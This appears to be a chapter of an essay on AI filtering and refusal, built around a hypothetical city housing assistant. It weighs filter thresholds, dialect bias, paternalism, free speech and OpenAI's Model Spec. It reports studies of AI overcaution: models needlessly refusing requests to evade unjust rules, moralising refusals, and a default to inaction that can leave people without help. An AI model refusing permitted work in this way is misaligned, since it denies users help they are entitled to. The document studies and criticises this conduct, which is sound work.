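Suppose the assistant drafts 100,000 replies a month. Of these, 200 are demeaning, all of them addressed to dialect speakers. Of the acceptable drafts, 19,800 are addressed to dialect speakers and 80,000 to other tenants. The city can run its filter at a lenient or a strict threshold.

| | No filter | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning replies that reach dialect speakers | 200 | 80 | 20 |
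| Acceptable replies to dialect speakers blocked | 0 | 99 (0.5%) | 396 (2%) |
| Acceptable replies to other tenants blocked | 0 | 80 (0.1%) | 400 (0.5%) |
| Share of blocked drafts that really were demeaning | | 40% | 18% |

The strict filter stops 60 more insults than the lenient one, but it also blocks 617 more acceptable replies. All of those insults were addressed to dialect speakers, so other tenants lose 320 acceptable replies and gain nothing. Dialect speakers are protected from the insults but lose the other 297 replies. Under the strict filter, they receive half of all the wrongful blocks, although they have only a fifth of the conversations.

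Comparing the groups doesn't settle which filter is fairer. The strict one widens the gap in wrongful blocks from 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points but narrows the ratio from 5:1 to 4:1. The city could equalise the rates at 0.5% by using the lenient threshold for dialect speakers and the strict one for everybody else, but this would let 80 insults through and block 320 extra replies to other tenants for no benefit. Using the strict filter for dialect speakers and none for others would stop 180 insults without blocking any replies to the other tenants. But the city would then have to sort tenants by how they write and give one group a more heavily filtered service.

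The choice depends on how bad an insult is compared with a blocked reply. Let *w* be the number of wrongly blocked replies that are as bad as one demeaning reply. The strict filter is better if

60*w* > additional acceptable replies blocked

The strict filter is better for dialect speakers only if *w* is above 297 ÷ 60 ≈ 5, and better for tenants as a whole only if *w* is above 617 ÷ 60 ≈ 10.3. If an insult is as bad as seven blocked replies (*w* = 7), the strict filter is better for dialect speakers but worse for tenants as a whole.

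In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) argues that the threshold people set is a more worrying source of harm than the biased score itself. An open toxicity model in Ghimire's test scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard English, but a score blocks nobody until someone decides how to use it. The city has therefore made a policy choice even if it keeps the supplier's default setting. The score still matters, because when it is biased the city has only bad thresholds to choose from.

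The harm a block causes also depends on what happens next. If the assistant quietly writes a second draft that passes, the tenant loses a few seconds. But if the tenant is locked out of their flat at midnight and gets an error message instead, the block may do more harm than many insults would.

### Refusing to help people break unjust rules

Models can also refuse requests without a separate filter. A refusal can prevent harm, but it also replaces the user's judgement about what they may know or do with the developer's. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of 32 models in which those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more requests needlessly (rank correlation 0.89).

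Earlier tests of needless refusal used harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous. Pattison and colleagues instead studied requests that do involve breaking a rule, but one that doesn't deserve obedience. The rule might come from someone with no authority to make it, be unjust or absurd, be sound but unfairly applied, or allow for a justified exception. A language model wrote 1,290 cases, including a control group in which the rule was fair. The researchers gave the cases to 18 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1.

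The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests to evade a bad rule. Even when helping required no knowledge that was dangerous in itself, they declined 59.6% of the time. In 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, the responses addressed whether the rule deserved obedience, but the models often refused anyway. Being more permissive didn't make a model better at distinguishing bad rules from fair ones. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests to evade bad rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade fair ones.

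The 75.4% includes replies that offered something else, such as sympathy or a route to legal help, as long as the user still couldn't do what they had asked. Suppose a lease forbids overnight guests, and a tenant having an operation on Monday asks how to hide a sister who will stay to look after them. A reply that explains why the rule may be unenforceable and drafts a letter to the landlord would count as declining. That may be the better answer for a city's assistant, because it challenges the rule openly and could help the next tenant too, but it helps this tenant less if the landlord takes a month to reply.

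Pattison and colleagues also kept only cases in which the injustice was obvious from the user's account. Real tenants sometimes leave out the landlord's side, and an assistant can't ask the landlord for it. The study is strong evidence that models refuse too readily when a rule is plainly bad, but it doesn't show how they should treat a disputed rule.

### How a refusal sounds

A refusal that blames the user also offends their dignity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts each and classified how they declined. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was wrong or illegal, and only 6% cited the model's own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%.

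Moral criticism may be appropriate when someone asks how to injure a neighbour. It is harder to defend in conversations about suicide and self-harm, because clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. About 40% of refusals in those conversations still presented the request as wrong. Li and colleagues worry that such refusals could make users feel ashamed, which is plausible, but they did not test how users react.

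In Li and colleagues' study, 39% of refusals already included some substantive alternative help. All of their prompts were harmful, whereas 796 of the 976 drafts that the city's strict filter blocks are acceptable. A tenant who reports a slur and gets a lecture about offensive language is insulted a second time, by the housing office. The honest response is to tell the tenant that an automatic filter stopped the reply and may have been wrong, and to give a telephone number.

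### When paternalism is defensible

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, such as refusing to show a tenant the form for giving up their flat because they might regret it. Refusing to help a tenant forge a payslip isn't paternalistic, because the forgery would harm the applicant who should have got the flat.

Mill opposed paternalism towards adults but allowed one exception. If someone is about to cross a bridge an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may hold him back, since the person presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Once the person knows about the danger, he may decide for himself whether to cross. Philosophers now call this soft paternalism. It protects people from choices they haven't made knowingly or voluntarily, while hard paternalism overrides even informed, voluntary choices.

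Soft paternalism justifies much of what a housing assistant might do. The assistant can warn a tenant that a notice is irrevocable and ask them to confirm. It can withhold information about suicide methods from someone who seems suicidal and give them a crisis line, because a crisis may pass and death is irreversible. The interference should be as brief as its purpose allows.

Hard paternalism is much more difficult for an assistant to justify than for a friend or a doctor. The assistant sees only a few messages, can't check what the tenant already knows, and applies the same rule to everyone who uses similar words. Refusing all questions about informal loans might save some tenants from a loan shark, but it would leave others without the information they need to recognise one. A refusal is also harder to justify when the tenant has nowhere else to ask.

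### Free speech and the interests of listeners

A filter that blocks a language model's output can affect users' freedom of speech, even though the model has no opinions to express. Users speak through models when they draft complaints and leaflets, and they also have an interest in what they can read. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, so it didn't matter whether the foreign publishers had any.

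Mill's defence of free discussion also rests largely on its benefits to listeners. A suppressed opinion may be true or partly true, and people who never meet objections to their beliefs forget the reasons for them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1972 that a state fails to respect its citizens' autonomy if it bans speech because they might come to believe something false. These arguments are strong reasons not to make general chatbots refuse to discuss immigration or to state the case for an unpopular policy.

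Mill's and Scanlon's arguments are weaker objections to filtering insults and false deadlines. Mill expected people to challenge errors in open debate, which a private chat doesn't offer. A tenant who asks for a date gains nothing from a wrong one, and a tenant whom the assistant insults may stop asking questions and so learn less. Scanlon's principle also limits the state's control over what others tell citizens, whereas a city that corrects its own website is choosing its own words. The city has a weaker case when its filter blocks a tenant's complaint, because those words are the tenant's.

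American law protects the companies more than the listeners. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editors' control over what they publish. On this reading, filtering is an editorial decision, so states can't easily stop platforms from removing opinions, as Florida and Texas have tried to do, or require them to moderate, as California and New York have tried to do. Mei thinks this result follows from existing doctrine but is a mistake that turns free speech into "a generalized veto on governance". If Mei is right about the doctrine, listeners can't use the law to get access to what a company's filter hides or protection from what it lets through.

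### Whose values count as neutral

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It required federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. Developers were not to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or could readily see them. The order described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, and cited an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders.

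Its supporters could point to a real problem. Google had stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people in February 2024 after it depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black and female candidates in hiring tests, which shows that the slant can affect decisions as well as pictures. A government may also set standards for what it buys, as the city does for its assistant.

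Critics replied that an order singling out one side's ideology isn't neutral. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that companies hoping for federal contracts would give up efforts to make their models less biased. Because training a model is expensive, a company may well sell the same one to everybody, so conditions on federal contracts can affect people who never deal with a federal agency. Mei describes a similar use of public money in the arts, where the administration made grants conditional on rejecting projects it thought promoted "gender ideology".

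The critics are right about the order's wording, but developers' choices aren't neutral either, since any judgement about bias depends on a standard. Some standards rest on reasons that more people could accept. A paired audit relies on the idea that the same household should get the same recommendation, which both supporters and opponents of diversity programmes can accept. Proposals to favour one group to repair past injustice are more divisive, so there is a stronger case for leaving them to elected councillors rather than a supplier's training team.

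### Strict priority, proportionality and participation

Under strict priority, one value always takes precedence over another. Like a strict duty, this can govern what officials decide, but it works badly for errors that a filter can reduce but not eliminate. If preventing insults always came before providing answers, the city would have to block thousands of acceptable replies to reduce the number of insults from 20 to 19, and would end up switching the assistant off. The city could not use a filter if providing answers always came first.

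Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test when a measure limits a right. They ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the limit on the right. The city's strict filter easily passes the first two parts, since it stops 180 of the 200 insults.

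It has trouble with the third. If both filters are the same model at different thresholds, the strict one blocks everything the lenient one does, plus another 677 drafts, of which 60 are demeaning and 617 acceptable. The city could block what the lenient filter catches and send those 677 to a clerk. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 56 hours a month, roughly a third of a full-time job. If the clerk judges correctly, the city still stops 180 insults but wrongly blocks 179 replies instead of 796, and the other 617 arrive late because of the review. A city that can afford the clerk has no good reason to use the strict filter alone, though it should include an emergency number in the message saying that a reply is on its way.

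Proportionality still requires somebody to judge how bad an insult is, and the people who receive the insults know more about this than the city's engineers. The city could show a panel of dialect speakers real examples of insults and blocked replies, and ask how many blocked replies they would accept to avoid one insult. If the typical answer is seven, the city has a value for *w*. But the panel can't decide alone whether to count the 320 replies that other tenants lose, because those tenants need a say too. The city can fairly tell them that four more in every thousand of their replies will fail so that their neighbours aren't insulted, and many of them could accept that reason.

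Participation has limits too. Members of a community disagree, as Chance and Chang's annotators did over some of the slurs, and the tenants with time to join a panel may not be typical. A vote also shouldn't decide everything. Even if most tenants were happy for the assistant to mark down applications written in the dialect, the city would still owe each applicant an equal hearing.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

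OpenAI has to settle such conflicts for hundreds of millions of users. Its Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the five values around which the company reorganised it:

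- faithfulness to human intent, or helping people pursue what matters to them;
- harm minimisation, which includes firm safety limits and attention to foreseeable consequences;
- honesty and transparency, including about what the model is unsure of;
- human agency, or strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves;
- care for the circumstances of those affected, and for relevant social norms.

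OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation of the five, but the Spec also ranks the sources of instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits. The businesses that build services on its models, which it calls developers, give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within the limits the developers set. In the housing case, the developer would be the city, which deploys the model. Mowshowitz (2026) closely compared the Spec with its previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged and the absolute prohibitions exactly the same. Users can override many of the other principles, which are defaults.

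The Spec thus gives strict priority to a few limits and leaves most other conflicts to judgement. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflicted. That default is sensible for an agent that might delete files, but it can harm someone who needs help, such as a tenant locked out at midnight.

The new Spec's position on paternalism is close to Mill's. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model that decides for itself what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The Spec also says models should approach questions objectively by default. Newsroom America reports that users can ask for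 a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess that they would like it.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach models or readers what to do in hard cases. The housing filter is a hard case because harm minimisation favours the strict threshold, human agency favours the lenient one, and care for those affected favours both. The list of values therefore helps the city notice what is at stake, but it doesn't determine *w*.

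A written rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their own developers' published rules and reports significant gaps between the rules and the models' behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. This is a weak form of participation, because people can comment but OpenAI decides.

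The chain of command also leaves some disputes unresolved. Suppose the city instructs the assistant not to help with rent strikes, and the tenants of the cold building ask for their leaflet. The city's instruction outranks the tenants' request as long as it stays within OpenAI's limits, so the model should decline. This ranking determines whom the model obeys, but it doesn't show that the city was right to give the instruction. The tenants still need a way to find out about the instruction, and councillors they can complain to about it.
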